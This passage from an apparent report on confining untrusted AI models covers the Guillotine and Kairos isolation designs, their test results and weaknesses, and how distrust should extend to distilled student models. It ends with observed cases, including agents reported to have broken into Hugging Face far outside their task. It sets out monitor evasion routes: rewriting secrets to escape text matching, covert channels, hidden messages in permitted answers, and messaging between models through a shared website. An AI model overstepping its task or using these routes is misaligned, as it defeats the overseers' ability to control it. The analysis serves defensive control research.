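### Isolating the machine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes special hardware and a hypervisor, a program that controls what other software on a machine can do. Like Proctor and Neumann's design, Guillotine avoids many timing channels by using separate processors. The model can't reach the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor can pause the model, read its memory and inspect everything it sends to a device or network.

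Guillotine has six levels of isolation, from supervised normal operation to destroying the hardware. At an intermediate level, the hypervisor cuts all the model's connections but leaves it powered so that people can examine it. Seven administrators control these levels. Five must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. So a model that had persuaded four of them could not gain more freedom or stop the other three from restricting it.

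Guillotine hypervisors also address influence between models by refusing connections from one another. Two models might still exchange messages through an ordinary website that both can reach, unless the hypervisors detect this. Mickens and colleagues leave open how to detect misbehavior, and their paper presents no prototype or measurements.

Hempel and colleagues built and tested Kairos, which runs an agent in a virtual machine, a software-created computer with its own operating system. A monitor outside the virtual machine examines every network request and every change to the user's files. If its policy neither permits nor forbids an action, the monitor can often postpone the decision while the agent works on a provisional copy of the files. Before the action becomes irreversible, a person or another model who has seen what the agent did next decides whether to release it.

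With GPT-4.1, attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2.7% of the time under Kairos and 47.0% without it. The agent completed 85% of tasks when nobody attacked it. A strict version that refused every doubtful action completed only 43%, so postponing decisions preserved much of the agent's usefulness. In another test, attacks that adapted to Kairos succeeded 8.8% of the time. All these tests used simulated tools, so they measured how well the monitor made decisions, not how strong the isolation was.

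Kairos guarantees that no action leaves the virtual machine without passing the monitor, even if the agent is fully malicious. But the guarantee excludes covert channels, and the monitor traces data by looking for matching text, so an untrusted model could rewrite a secret to keep the monitor from recognizing it.

The designs require trust in different things:

| Design | What users have to trust | What can still pass |
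|---|---|---|
| FIDES with fixed answers | The labels, the policy and the code that enforces both | Free text that bypasses the planner, and signals through timing |
| Metere's monitor | The monitor, its host computer and approved producers of images and sound | The message's meaning, and encodings that the tests missed |
| Verification of inference | The logs, the verification server, the secrecy of the sampling and the absence of side channels | Anything the model itself would write |
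| Guillotine | The chips, the hypervisor, the physical switches and the misbehavior detector | Information hidden in permitted answers |
| Kairos | The isolation layer, the host, the monitor and the company that provides the model | Information hidden in permitted actions |

A developer can combine these designs. For example, an agent that may return only one of eight labels can convey at most 3 bits per answer if separate hardware and fixed release times remove timing signals. But such an agent can't write an essay or a program, and none of these designs sets a comparably small limit on what an untrusted model can convey in free text.

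### Students of an untrusted model

Isolating a running model achieves little if its influence can escape through training. A developer might confine a teacher model, train a student model on a million of its answers, and then give the student unrestricted internet access. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a confined program may call an untrusted program only if that program is confined too. The same reasoning suggests that developers should treat a student trained on an untrusted model's output as untrusted until someone shows otherwise.

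Biba's low-water mark policy gives nearly the same rule, except that evidence can't restore a program's status. Many of the students it covers may be harmless.

The rule also applies to a second student that learns from the first, and to any judge or filter trained on an untrusted model's answers. DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialist models into one, which would be untrusted if any of the specialists were. Restricting the teacher to fixed labels doesn't avoid the problem, since 1,000 answers with eight options each can carry 3,000 bits, and naming one of 16 traits takes only four bits.

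How much evidence a developer needs before trusting a student should depend on how the student will be used. A few tests might be enough for a student that corrects spelling, while one that handles payments would need far more. Letting a student monitor its own teacher would be unwise, because the student may have acquired the trait it is supposed to detect. A developer can also make the student easier to trust by limiting the training data to problems with a single correct answer that a program can check, which leaves the teacher little choice in what it writes.

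The rule would take a lot of work to follow. Developers would have to record which models contributed to every training set, which they can't fully do for text from the web. Applied strictly, the rule could make nearly every recent model untrusted, and the label would no longer help developers decide which models to isolate. A practical version might cover only datasets known to come from particular models, but it would miss some influence.

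Isolation also makes the student more expensive to use. If protecting it takes 2.8 times as many tokens, as CaMeL did for input, the student would be cheaper than a trusted, unprotected model only if its tokens cost less than about 36% as much, even before counting the tasks that the protection blocks. Since developers often distill models to save money, this could remove much of the benefit. It would make more sense to reserve the strictest isolation for students with access to valuable data or powerful tools.

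### Observed cases

The evidence that people have exploited covert channels in operating systems is Millen's report that Bob Morris confirmed it in one word. Millen gives no number, date or example. He thought such attacks were difficult because a Trojan horse had to find sensitive data and leak it slowly without triggering an alarm.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published its investigation of how the agents had behaved and worked together. Hempel and colleagues cite the incident as an example of agents compromising systems far outside their task. A break-in is not by itself evidence of a covert channel, but Schroeder de Witt cites research indicating that sufficiently capable agents can set up hidden channels that are hard to detect.

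Neither case gives a base rate, the share of comparable runs in which confinement fails. The number of failures is uncertain because a successful hidden channel may leave no sign. Ten known cases would imply about 100 in total if investigators discover one in ten, but about 10,000 if they discover one in 1,000.

The number of opportunities is just as uncertain, because outsiders don't know how many supposedly isolated agents companies have run. Agents in the same incident don't count as independent failures. METR investigated after a serious break-in, and hidden communication that did no visible harm would have been less likely to prompt an investigation.

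To estimate a rate, developers would have to audit a random sample of runs, including those where nothing seemed to go wrong. They could also plant known signals in some runs and measure what share of the signals the auditors detect.
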